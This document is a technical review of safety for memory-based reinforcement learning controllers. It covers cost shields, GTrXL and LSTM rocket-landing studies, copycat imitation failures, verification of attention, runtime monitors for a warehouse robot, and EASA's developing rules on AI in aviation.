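The shield makes actions that are predicted to exceed the budget less likely, but does not block them. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the policy gives a 90% chance to an action with a predicted cost of 5 and a 10% chance to one with a predicted cost of 2. The shield multiplies the first probability by $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and leaves the second unchanged. After rescaling, the robot still takes the overspending action 55% of the time. The paper calls the predicted margin a soft risk signal, not a hard certificate. A stricter variant removes actions predicted to overspend, but if no actions are left, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

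The accompanying theorem concerns the margin, which is the remaining budget minus the predicted future cost. It states that

$$\text{next margin} \ge \text{present margin} - \text{cost-prediction error} - L_Q\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the error in predicting the agent's next internal state and $L_Q$ is how strongly that error can affect the predicted cost. A positive margin is thus safe only if it exceeds the errors, and these can add up. If they came to 0.05 per step, they could use up a budget of 10 within 200 steps.

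After a short adaptation period, the shielded agent earned more reward than a strong earlier agent in four of the five tasks, and its average cost was equal or lower in all five. It stayed within the budget at most of the levels tested, but violations occurred mostly when the budget was close to zero, the setting closest to safety-critical control. The limit is also weaker than SCARED's because it applies to the average over all episodes, so a low-cost episode can offset a high-cost one.

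A further weakness is that the shield and the policy read the history through the same encoder. If that encoder loses the information about the worker behind the shelf, the policy will drive on and the shield will predict a low cost for doing so.

The same team also tried to improve Safe AD in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on recordings of a teacher that explores cautiously when its budget is small, then added A-Lag, which applies the Lagrangian method during operation instead of training. A-Lag multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(-\lambda \hat{c})$, where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost of the next step, and rescales the results. After every episode, it raises $\lambda$ if the agent exceeded its budget and lowers it if the agent stayed under.

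A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five tasks, and a lower final return in four. But $\lambda$ starts at zero in each new environment, so the correction begins only after an episode has gone over budget. The correction also considers only the immediate cost, so it can't avoid an action that is harmless now but leads to a collision ten steps later. The paper proves that for a fixed history, raising $\lambda$ never raises the predicted cost, but states that this does not guarantee that the agent will meet the budget.

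### Shields that block actions

A shield can give a much stronger guarantee if it relies on a model of the environment instead of learned predictions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) studies shields for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid certain states. The shield needs a partial model of the environment and a state estimator, which uses the observations to work out which states the agent might be in. The shield permits only actions that are safe according to the model.

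For the warehouse robot, the shield could keep a list of every situation consistent with the robot's observations. Once a worker steps behind the shelf, the list includes "worker behind the shelf" until an observation rules it out, and until then the shield blocks driving round the corner at full speed. This removes the main weakness of the CMDP, because the shield blocks any action that could cause a collision, even if a worker is there in only one run out of a thousand.

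A shield of this kind also does not depend on the transformer's memory, so the robot will still slow down even if the transformer has lost the information about the worker. Keeping the list up to date is state tracking, which a short program with the right model can do exactly, however long the task lasts.

The guarantee depends on the model and the sensors. The model can leave out many details, including the exact probabilities, but it must include every dangerous event that can happen. If a worker can enter the aisle through a door that isn't in the model, the shield will allow the robot to drive into them. With a very cautious model, the robot may have to treat every hidden corner as occupied and get hardly any work done.

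In the 2022 experiments, only agents with a shield explored safely. Agents given the state estimator's output without a shield benefited from the extra information but still did not explore safely. Shielded agents often learned faster because they wasted no time on unsafe actions. The experiments also showed that an agent can learn to imitate the shield if the designer switches it off gradually, and that the agent still performs well afterwards. Once the shield is off, however, nothing blocks an unsafe action, and safety again depends on what the network has learned and remembers.

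## How do these agents behave outside their training conditions?

A controller can leave its training conditions because the world changes, for example when an engine loses thrust or a sensor fails, or because its own small errors add up. Memory can help in both cases, since the last few seconds of observations often show what has gone wrong. It can also do harm, because it keeps faulty readings and past mistakes.

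GTrXL did clearly better than an LSTM at rocket landing under the same disturbances. However, the comparison was made only in simulation, and the test disturbances came from the same ranges as those in training.

### Why a lander needs memory

A lander can detect that one of its engines has failed by comparing its recent commands with the acceleration that followed, but not from a single measurement of position and speed. *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro, 2019) tested a recurrent policy in four simulated environments, including a Mars landing with random engine failures and an asteroid landing with unknown dynamics. According to *6-DOF Atmospheric Rocket Landing Guidance using Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Carradori, 2024), the recurrent policy consistently outperformed a conventional guidance law and a policy without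 memory.

Researchers in this field use the term meta-reinforcement learning for a form of in-context reinforcement learning in which masses, winds or faults vary at random from one training episode to the next. *Integrated Guidance and Control for Lunar Landing using a Stabilized Seeker* (2021) took this approach, with recurrent layers in both the policy and the value estimate. An agent trained this way learns to distinguish the variants it met in training, so it may have no suitable response to a fault outside that range.

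### The 98.7% lunar landing figure

*Multi-Phase Spacecraft Trajectory Optimization via Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) reports that an earlier GTrXL agent achieved 98.7% successful lunar landings under navigation errors and thrust uncertainty, but gives neither the number of trials nor the size of the disturbances. The paper cites *Meta-reinforcement learning for adaptive spacecraft guidance during finite-thrust rendezvous missions* (Federici, Scorsoglio and colleagues, 2022) for this figure, but that study is about spacecraft meeting in orbit and trains a fully connected network and a recurrent one, not GTrXL.

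Federici and Furfaro (2024) applied GTrXL to a planetary landing in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Transformer Networks for Space Guidance Applications*. They compared it with a feed-forward network, which has no memory, so their study can't show that attention beats recurrence. Carradori reports that the transformer reduced the average final position error by about 50% and the velocity error by about 20% in simulated landings without an atmosphere.

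The 98.7% figure may have come from Carradori's own thesis, in which a GTrXL agent stayed within most of the landing limits in 987 of 1,000 simulated flights, though the match could be a coincidence. The simulated landings were on Earth, not the Moon, and the count leaves out vertical speed. The figure should not be used as evidence until someone traces it to a lunar experiment.

### GTrXL and LSTM on the same rocket

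*Transformer-Based Robust Feedback Guidance for Atmospheric Powered Landing* (Carradori, Sagliano and Mooij, 2025) simulates a 15-metre rocket stage that starts about 2 km above the ground, descending at about 100 m/s. The network controls the thrust, the engine angle and four fins. The stage has to land within 10 m of the target, nearly upright and hardly rotating, with a vertical speed below 2 m/s and a horizontal speed below 1.5 m/s.

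Carradori and colleagues used PPO to train a GTrXL agent and an LSTM agent to land a simulated rocket. Before each flight, the simulator draws a new starting position, speed and mass. It also changes the air density by up to 10% and the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 15%, and adds wind and sometimes gusts. The agents receive noisy measurements of the rocket's position, motion and mass, but not the true air density or the wind. The LSTM landed about as close to the target as the GTrXL, but its average tilt and rotation at touchdown were two to seven times larger.

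The thesis gives more detail, from a version of the task in which the networks received exact measurements. Carradori counted how many of 1,000 flights met every limit except the one on vertical speed. Sorted by size, the networks did as follows (the LSTM sizes are estimates from the layer dimensions):

| Network | Weights | Flights within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| GTrXL, width 64 | 215,000 | 28 |
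| LSTM, 128 units | about 240,000 | 278 |
| GTrXL, width 128, without past actions and rewards as inputs | 330,000 | about 450 |
| LSTM, 256 units | about 510,000 | 489 |
| GTrXL, width 128, smaller encoder | 553,000 | 1,000 |
| GTrXL, width 128 | 586,000 | 987 |
| GTrXL, width 256 | 1,795,000 | 993 |

The table only partly supports Carradori's conclusion that LSTMs are unsuitable for this problem. GTrXL did about twice as well as the LSTM among networks with 510,000 to 586,000 weights, but the LSTM did better among the smallest networks and improved a great deal when made larger. A still larger LSTM might have closed more of the gap, although training it would have been slow, since the 256-unit version already took nine days, compared with five for the standard GTrXL.

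Each row also appears to come from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Carradori tuned the reward by trial and error before the comparison and kept most training settings the same for every network, which may have favoured GTrXL.

Long memory does not explain GTrXL's advantage. When Carradori cut GTrXL's memory from 250 steps to 125, all 1,000 flights stayed within the limits. With 75 steps, 980 did, and the other 20 stopped a few metres above the ground. A flight lasts about 330 steps, or 35 seconds, so a few seconds of history are probably enough to estimate the wind and the air density. Ni and colleagues' transformers learned more slowly than LSTMs on this kind of task, which is another reason not to generalise from one simulated rocket.

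### What the landing tests leave out

The excluded limit on vertical speed, 2 m/s, is important. The standard GTrXL in the thesis touched down at 4.9 m/s on average and never met the limit. In the 2025 version, the average was about 3 m/s, and only about 70 of 1,000 flights met the limit.

The remedy was a simple formula that takes over from the network in the last few metres. If the rocket is at height $h$ with downward speed $v$ and should touch down at speed $v_{\text{target}}$, it needs an upward acceleration of

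$$a = \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{target}}^2}{2h}.$$

At a height of 3 m and a speed of 10 m/s, slowing to 1 m/s by touchdown requires a deceleration of 16.5 m/s², and the engine can supply about 18.5 m/s² beyond what it needs to cancel gravity. With a conventional rule added to the network, all 1,000 flights of one GTrXL policy in the thesis met every limit, so the safe touchdown depends on the rule as well as the network. *Transformer-Based Atmospheric Rocket Landing Guidance Using Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Carradori, Sagliano and Mooij, 2026) reports a success rate of up to 99.7%.

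The test flights were new, but their disturbances came from the training ranges. They show that the agent can handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar conditions. They can't show what happens if the air density is off by 20% or a fin jams, or whether GTrXL or the LSTM would cope better. (Even within the training ranges, 1,000 successes out of 1,000 are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.)

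The spacecraft study by Jain and colleagues is less informative about unfamiliar conditions. They trained GTrXL to steer a simulated two-stage rocket for 961 seconds, from launch to a target orbit, with empty boosters and stages dropped at three points along the way. The size of the final orbit was off by 1.8%, or about 440 km, and its inclination by 0.3 degrees. One policy handled all four phases of the flight, which usually have separate controllers.

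Jain and colleagues credit attention with recognising the changes from one phase to the next, but the network receives the number of the current phase as an input, along with position, velocity, mass and remaining time. The simulated flight is deterministic, so these inputs describe the full state and an optimal policy needs no memory. The study also has no recurrent baseline and leaves abnormal conditions to future work.

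### Copying the past instead of reacting

Imitation learning can fail in operation even if the environment stays the same as in training. An expert's action usually resembles the one before it, so a network that sees its past actions can predict most of the expert's actions by repeating the last one. Suppose an expert robot waits 50 steps for a door to open and then drives for 50 steps. Copying the previous action is correct at 98 of the 99 steps after the first, but a robot that has learned only to copy will never start driving, even after the door opens.

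Researchers call this the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. A network without access to past actions would have to base its actions on the door. A longer history gives the network more of these shortcuts, so adding memory can reduce prediction error on the recordings while making the robot perform worse.

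Learning by acting gives some protection against copying past actions, because an agent that never drives through the door earns no reward. In the landing experiments, GTrXL received its last 250 actions and rewards as extra inputs. Carradori removed these inputs and widened the network to make up for the lost weights, and the landings stayed about as good. The policy, which was trained by acting, evidently did not need the inputs that make copying easiest.

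### Robots that retrieve only part of their history

Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with real robots in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*. Their policy, HALO, learns from recordings of a person steering the robot through household tasks that last up to eight minutes. The tasks can require it to remember where it put an object or how many pieces of bread are already in the oven. They tested it on the RememBench benchmark and on five real tasks, using a fixed robot arm and a mobile robot.

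Shah and colleagues warn that giving such a policy its whole history can cause two problems. Attention may pick up details that predicted the expert's actions only by coincidence, and the robot's own mistakes enter the history, where they can lead to more mistakes. HALO has a separate remedy for each problem.

To direct attention to useful events, Shah and colleagues train the same network to answer questions about the recording, such as where the robot put a mug. Vision models first turn the recording into a written summary. A language model then writes questions and answers, and a check removes about 20% of them. The training loss is

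$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{questions}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the questions. To answer correctly, the network has to find the step where the robot put the mug down, and it uses the same retrieval mechanism when it chooses actions.

To limit the effect of accumulated errors, HALO gives zero weight to all but the $k$ stored entries that best match the current step. In the earlier example, where the relevant step scores 4 and the other 499 score 0, ordinary attention gives the relevant step a weight of about 0.10. Keeping only the five highest-scoring steps raises that weight to 0.93, but the network then can't use a step ranked sixth or lower, however important it is.

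The question training raised the success rate by 7 percentage points, and the restricted attention raised it by 9. HALO succeeded in 41% of attempts, 12 percentage points more than retrieval by hand-written rules. A policy that relied only on a vision-language model's judgement of relevance succeeded in 18%.

The policy improved when restricted attention made it use less of what it had stored, which is good evidence that access to a longer history can worsen a robot's performance. The gain from the questions is harder to interpret, because they may have stopped the network from relying on coincidences or may have taught it to store more useful content, as image reconstruction did for the transformer in Memory Gym. A 41% success rate is far too low for tasks in which a failure could hurt someone.

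### How long a bad reading lasts

Transformers and recurrent networks can both retain a faulty observation, but they do so differently. Suppose glare makes an occupied aisle look empty to the warehouse robot for one step. At ten steps a second, a transformer with a 512-step window keeps the faulty observation intact for about 51 seconds.

After about 500 steps, an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.99 would retain less than 1% of the false reading. With a gate of 0.999, which suits a network that has to remember a worker for that long, it would retain about 60%. Recurrent agents can also have this problem in practice. In Wang and colleagues' CartPole test, one noisy image changed an LRU agent's actions up to 100 steps later.

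Attention can also suppress a faulty reading. If 100 correct readings match the query as well as the faulty one does, the faulty one gets only about 1% of the weight. This dilution, which also makes counting hard for a transformer, doesn't help if the robot glimpsed the aisle only once or if the faulty reading matches the query better than the correct ones do.

State tracking is different again, because an error may never fade. If the sensor on the warehouse gate's button registers a press that never happened, a recurrent network that flips one bit at every press will have the gate's position wrong until an observation of the gate itself corrects it.

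The landing experiments test a milder problem. Carradori added random errors to the measurements and controls during both training and testing, and all 1,000 flights still met every limit except the one on vertical speed. The measurement errors were new at every step and averaged zero, so a network can reduce them by combining several readings. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the typical error to a third. A sensor that is stuck or consistently off repeats the same error, which averaging can't remove. The stored history makes this problem worse, because it contains hundreds of readings consistent with the faulty one.

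An attention memory has one practical advantage over a recurrent one. If a monitor detects a faulty reading, the designer can mask that step so that no later query retrieves it, whereas a recurrent state has already mixed the reading with everything else. The monitor could use a signal such as the disagreement between networks in Jeddi and colleagues' agent. Masking is incomplete, though, because later steps may have already copied content from the faulty one.

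Operators also have to make sure the memory is empty at the start of each flight. Carradori and colleagues describe GTrXL's memory as containing outputs from earlier flights as well as the current one. If a deployed controller worked like that, a sensor fault on one flight could affect the next.

### Flights that last too long

An episode that runs longer than those in training can cause problems even if everything important is still within the context window. Carradori and colleagues ended their training flights after at most 40 seconds, and elapsed time is one of the network's inputs. If a rocket had to hover past that limit until the landing site was clear, the network would receive time values that never occurred in training. In Jain and colleagues' ascent, the corresponding input is the fraction of time remaining, which reaches zero at 961 seconds and would then turn negative.

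Such inputs can be useful when every mission has the same length. When mission lengths vary, a designer can leave them out or vary the length of the training episodes widely. Either change removes only one source of failure, since Gupta and colleagues' agents got worse at finding objects well before the end of their long test, when nothing had yet dropped out of the window.

### Keeping the memory small

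If unnecessary history causes errors, an agent could keep only what it needs. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that minimum. In one of its tasks, a robot sees which of two sides to grasp an object on and which of two slots to place it in, and then has to wait. During the wait, the expert it imitates acts the same way in all four cases, but the robot has to remember both choices, which takes 2 bits. After grasping the object it needs only 1 bit, for the slot, and after placing the object it needs none.

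Two histories can share one memory state if they end in the same observation, the expert would act the same way now, and this stays true after any continuation that could follow both. If these groups don't overlap, the least memory that an exact imitator needs at step $t$ is

$$H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t),$$

the average number of bits needed to specify the group $\Gamma_t$ when the robot already has the current observation $O_t$. A fact that the robot will see again before it needs it costs nothing.

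Li and colleagues trained a recurrent policy whose entire memory is one code from a small list, for example of 16 codes. In one task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changed how the arm moved but not what the expert did. The policy learned to ignore the mass almost completely, storing at most 0.04 bits about it, and succeeded in 91% to 99% of attempts. A version that also had to identify the mass stored up to 8.7 bits about it.

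The agents had more trouble learning what to store than storing it. In the longest task with camera images, agents given ordinary training succeeded in 8% of attempts, and none of eight runs acquired the necessary memory. Li and colleagues added a training objective that makes the memory predict the expert's future behaviour. Six of the eight runs then acquired the memory, and the success rate rose to 57%. However, the objective can make the network store more than it needs, and it still fails at longer delays. In a separate recall test with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 runs that had to remember two or three bits passed.

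Checks by Li and colleagues also reveal reliance on accidental cues, which success rates can hide. When they let the observations reveal the correct slot, success rose from 59% to 96%. At two strengths of this leak, they flagged 11 of 15 and 8 of 14 policies for placing the object correctly without enough memory of the slot. These policies would presumably fail if the cue disappeared. A robot can also use its own body as memory, for example by holding its arm slightly to one side until it has to choose, but bumping the arm would then erase that memory.

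A memory with 16 possible states has little room for coincidences or sensor noise, which makes it an attractive remedy for both. But it has a weakness outside the training conditions, because Li and colleagues calculate how much memory is needed from situations that the expert encounters. The expert never needed the object's mass, so the ideal small memory discards it, but the mass may matter if the object slips and the robot has to catch it. A transformer that still has the earlier steps in its window could in principle retrieve the mass from them, provided that it learned to do so during training.

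## What can be tested, proved or monitored before deployment?

If the object never slips during testing, the tests will not show that the robot has discarded information about the object's mass. Passing every test supports claims only about the conditions the testers sampled, and even under those conditions, showing that failures are rare takes many trials.

### How many clean trials are enough?

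Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is so high that this probability is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so testers can rule out such a $p$ with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that they cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

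Showing that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the plan allows for one failure, it takes about 47,000. If the designers retrain the network after a failure, the count starts again, because the new weights make it a different controller.

At 25 seconds per run, the warehouse robot could complete 30,000 runs in about nine days. But a worker is behind the shelf in only one run out of a thousand, so a robot that forgets one worker in ten would collide once in 10,000 runs. To show that it forgets fewer than one worker in 10,000, the testers need 30,000 runs with a worker there. Waiting for these to occur naturally would take about 30 million runs, or 24 years.

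In a simulator, testers can put a worker behind the shelf every time, which brings the number back to 30,000. The result then depends on how closely the simulated worker and camera resemble real ones, and it covers only the hazards they thought to include.

### Why long histories are hard to sample

An agent with memory can respond differently to the same view after different histories, so testers have to sample histories as well as situations. Suppose a worker steps behind the shelf in one run out of 1,000, a forklift then blocks the robot for several minutes in one out of 100, and glare spoils the last clear view in one out of 100. If these events are independent, all three occur in one run out of 10 million. Twenty events that may or may not happen give more than a million combinations, even before counting differences in order and timing.

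Testing also takes longer when an agent keeps its memory for long periods. If a robot works eight-hour shifts without clearing its memory, one independent trial lasts eight hours, and 30,000 trials add up to 27 years. Shorter trials that each start with an empty memory would miss failures that occur only with a full one. For example, a test of Gupta and colleagues' agents that stopped at 10,000 steps would have missed the agents' later decline.

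A fixed context window makes an agent easier to test. GTrXL's stacked layers cannot pass on anything from more than 6,144 steps back, which is about ten minutes at ten steps a second. A trial therefore needs only about ten minutes of history before the decision it tests, provided that history is typical of real operation. An LSTM has no such cut-off, nor does a transformer that passes memory vectors or summaries forward.

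### How bounds pass through a network

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The verifier, a program that tries to construct the proof, starts with a range for each input. For example, a distance reading of 4.0 m with an error of up to 0.1 m becomes the range from 3.9 to 4.1 m. The verifier then computes a range for the output of each layer in turn until it reaches the action. If every action in the final range is safe, the controller acts safely on all those inputs. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the proof can fail even when the controller is safe on those inputs.

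Weighted sums are easy to bound, and verifiers have good methods for simple functions such as ReLU. Attention is harder because it multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, first queries by keys and then weights by values. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from an established bound for one such product. If a query entry $q$ lies between $q^L$ and $q^U$, and a key entry $k$ lies between $k^L$ and $k^U$, then

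$$qk \le k^U q + q^L k - q^L k^U.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $q$ and $k$, so the verifier can carry it into the next layer. If both entries lie between −1 and 1, the bound is $q - k + 1$. At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the true product is −1 but the bound is 3. A second bound, $k - q + 1$, is exact at that point but gives 3 instead of −1 at $q = -1$ and $k = 1$. The smaller of the two bounds is never off by more than 1.

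Taking the smaller bound everywhere would solve much of the problem, but the result is no longer linear, and the number of linear pieces the verifier has to track would grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao avoid this by writing the smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ as $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, since earlier verifiers can already find tight linear bounds for ReLU.

The softmax makes every attention weight depend on all the scores, but *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that, at least for a single attention head, the products of uncertain queries and keys are what make exact verification hard. If the query is known exactly, one can compute the exact worst case over uncertain stored steps in polynomial time. If the query is also uncertain, the problem is NP-hard even with only two steps, so no efficient method can solve every case exactly unless P = NP. The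 NP-hard case normally applies to controllers, because sensor noise affects the present reading as well as the stored ones.

Ataei also points out that existing verifiers don't guarantee how loose their bounds are, so an engineer cannot tell whether a weak result comes from a fragile network or a loose bound. The error of the paper's own method shrinks at least as fast as the square of the input range, so halving the range cuts the guaranteed error to about a quarter.

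### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to find the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. If a controller had a constant of 5, a sensor error of 0.01 could change its action by at most 0.05. Kim and colleagues proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

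To see why, suppose each step is a single number and all the learned weights are 1. If the present step is 0, its query matches every stored step equally well, so the output is their plain average. For a long history that is half 10s and half −10s, that average is 0. If the present step changes to 0.01, the scores become 0.1 for the 10s and −0.1 for the −10s, and the output rises to about 1, 100 times the change. With stored values of 100 and −100, the same change moves the output by about 76. The amplification grows with the spread of the stored values, so it has no limit if the stored values are unbounded.

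*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, and that this restriction matters little in practice. Real sensors, for example, have limited ranges. But the known bounds on the constant grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. They also multiply from layer to layer. If each of 12 layers could amplify a change fivefold, the bound for the whole network would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. For a real controller, the looseness of the known bounds is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of a global constant.

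### What researchers have verified

Recent work on verifying transformers deals with small models or small parts of larger ones. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested their method on ten networks that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to show that the classification stays the same when the vectors for certain words move by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. On most tasks the new method was more precise than the best earlier one, though slower. Liu, Zhang and Zhao still describe transformer verification as at "a very early stage".

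Ataei tested all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and obtained bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from two widely used methods. However, each bound covers only one head and small changes to that head's input, so it does not prove anything about GPT-2's output. The tested ranges are also hard to transfer to control, because a distance between word vectors does not correspond to a sensor error in metres or degrees.

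A controller also has many inputs to bound. A 512-step window with 20 sensor readings per step contains 10,240 numbers. The total rises to 122,880 if GTrXL's stacked layers pass on information from 6,144 steps back. If its queries and keys have 256 entries per layer, like its stored vectors, the attention scores for one decision require about 1.6 million products, each with its own approximation error.

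A recurrent network receives only the 20 new readings at each step, but the verifier must also bound the hidden state it carries forward, and do so again after every update. If each update made the computed range 1% wider than it should be, the range would be 163 times too wide after 512 steps. An LSTM has the same difficulty with products, because its gates scale its memory and so multiply uncertain numbers.

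An LRU is easier in this respect, because the fixed factors that shrink its hidden state shrink old errors too. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and each new reading adds an uncertainty of at most $u$. The total uncertainty in that entry of the state then never exceeds

$$u + 0.99u + 0.99^2u + \dots = \frac{u}{1-0.99} = 100u,$$

however long the robot runs. With a factor of 0.999, which remembers for longer, the limit is $1{,}000u$. Longer memory makes the bound looser, but the bound holds for an operation of any length. The layers that read the state still need their own bounds.

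A proof of this kind may also establish the wrong property. A robot that ignores its history completely would pass any test that its action stays the same when old readings change slightly. For the warehouse robot, the useful claim is that it approaches the corner slowly after every history in which a worker went behind the shelf and did not come out. Proving this requires describing all those histories in terms of camera images, which is much harder than specifying a small range around one recording.

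### From one decision to a control loop

All of these results are open-loop, meaning that they cover a network's output for a given set of inputs. But a controller's actions also change what it observes next. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes how closed-loop verification accounts for this with reachability analysis, which computes the set of states a system can enter within a certain time.

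1. Start with a set of possible states. For example, a robot may be 10.0 to 10.2 m from a wall.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the actions that the controller can take in those states, say a speed of 0.9 to 1.1 m/s towards the wall.
3. Use a model of the machine to compute the possible next states. After 0.1 seconds the robot is 9.89 to 10.11 m from the wall.
4. Repeat this for as long as the proof has to cover. If none of the sets includes a collision, the system is safe for that long.

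The range widened from 20 to 22 cm in one step. If it kept widening by 2 cm per step, it would be 1.2 m wide after 50 steps, and the verifier might report a collision that cannot happen. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) presents a method that reduces the computation needed for such calculations. The method embeds the control loop in a larger system, and a single simulated path of that system yields boxes that contain every reachable state.

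The methods reviewed in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* are for controllers that act only on the present state. If the controller has memory, the reachable set must also include everything the memory might contain. The transformer in the earlier example adds 10,240 numbers to the state, compared with 512 for an LSTM layer with 256 units.

Boxes also describe histories poorly. Two successive readings from a slow robot are almost equal, but a box with a separate range for each reading includes histories in which the robot jumps back and forth at every step. The network may respond badly to these impossible histories, and the proof then fails even if the real system is safe.

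Nobody seems to have published a verified control loop that uses a transformer as its memory. This conclusion is tentative because relevant work could appear in control engineering, robotics or machine learning. However, a verified loop with camera input and a window of hundreds of steps would be surprising, given the present scale of verification.

### Runtime assurance when the hazard is hidden

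If nobody can prove that the network is safe, a separate monitor can supervise it and hand control to a simpler, trusted controller when the network nears an unsafe condition. This approach is called runtime assurance. Unlike the shields described earlier, which correct individual actions, it replaces the whole controller for a time.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.1 seconds to react. It travels 0.2 m before it starts to brake and another 1.0 m before it stops, so the monitor has to switch at least 1.2 m from a visible, stationary obstacle. The monitor needs only a reliable distance sensor and a short formula, which engineers can test and verify separately.

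The formula doesn't work for a worker behind a shelf, because the robot can't measure the distance to them. The monitor can instead assume that someone might walk out from any blind corner. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1.1 seconds to stop, and a worker walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 m in that time. The robot itself travels 1.2 m while stopping, so it must start braking at least 2.85 m from the corner. At 1.5 m from the corner, it may drive at no more than about 1.2 m/s, and at 0.5 m the limit is below 0.4 m/s.

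Such a monitor needs no memory, but it slows the robot at every corner, as a shield with a very cautious model does. To avoid that, the monitor needs information beyond the robot's current view, which could come from a ceiling camera or, as in a shield, from its own record of where a worker might be.

A monitor that only looks for unusual inputs will not help. If the worker's arrival has dropped out of the transformer's window and nothing has carried it forward, the window may contain exactly the same images as on a run without a worker. Any monitor that reads only this window must then produce the same output in both cases, whether it uses disagreement between several networks, the agent's value estimate or a separate anomaly detector.

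An independent monitor can also reduce the amount of testing. If the learned controller fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 and the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those failures, a collision occurs in fewer than one run in a million. Testers could support the first figure with about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the second with about 3,000 staged failures that the monitor catches every time. Testing the combined system directly would take about 3 million runs without a collision. The monitor's trials must include the kinds of failure the controller really produces. If both systems rely on the same camera, a dirty lens could cause the controller to fail and the monitor to miss the failure.

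The backup controller also needs a safe action to take. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a landing rocket cannot. Its monitor would have to switch to the backup while there was still enough height and fuel to land, even if that meant overriding a network that was about to recover by itself.

### Do attention weights explain a decision?

The network already computes attention weights, which show how much each step stored in memory contributes to a head's weighted average. If the step that shows the worker gets a weight of almost zero in every head, the agent is probably not reading that step directly, which can be a useful warning for an engineer. The restricted attention used by Shah and colleagues makes this warning more definite, because it gives all but a few entries a weight of exactly zero.

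A high attention weight is much harder to interpret. Ataei describes an attention head as two circuits, one that determines where to attend and one that determines what to write, and the weights show only where the head attends. Suppose a head gives one stored step a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first step's content pushes the policy towards braking by 0.01 before weighting and the second's by 2, their weighted contributions are 0.009 and 0.2, so the step with the lower weight has over 20 times as much influence.

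In later layers, an attention weight does not clearly show which step the agent is using. The vector stored for step 300 may contain information that an earlier layer retrieved from step 50, so a plot would show attention to step 300 when the relevant information came from step 50. Different weights can also have the same effect. If ten stored images of an empty aisle have the same content, attention can move from one to another without changing the action.

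The attention plots of Jeddi and colleagues' agent have these weaknesses. Experiments that change the memory, such as Cherepanov and colleagues' test with noise, are more convincing. Another option is to measure how strongly each past observation affects the value estimate, as Wang and colleagues do. Their measure also works for recurrent networks.

For the warehouse robot, engineers could take a recording with a worker and replace the steps that show the worker with matching steps from a run without one. If the robot approaches the corner at the same speed in both versions, the memory of the worker isn't affecting its speed. Real images are better replacements than noise, since a network may react to noise only because its training data contained none. Engineers can use the attention weights to help choose which steps to replace. The sampling problem remains, because the comparison covers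 only the histories that the engineers try.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation regulators ask for evidence about the whole system and its development. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says the developer must define what the system is for and the conditions in which it will operate, then show, with evidence in proportion to the risk, that it works safely and reliably in those conditions. This evidence includes robustness tests, checks that the training data are representative, and monitoring in service. EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal conditions.

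Memory makes some of this harder, though none of it is specific to transformers. A description of the operating conditions usually lists things like weather and speed. For an agent with memory, it would also have to include how long an episode can last and how long the agent may have to remember something.

EASA's framework covers reinforcement learning only partly so far. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules on AI, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning later. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*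 reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments and was planning a second proposal to apply the rules to individual areas of aviation.

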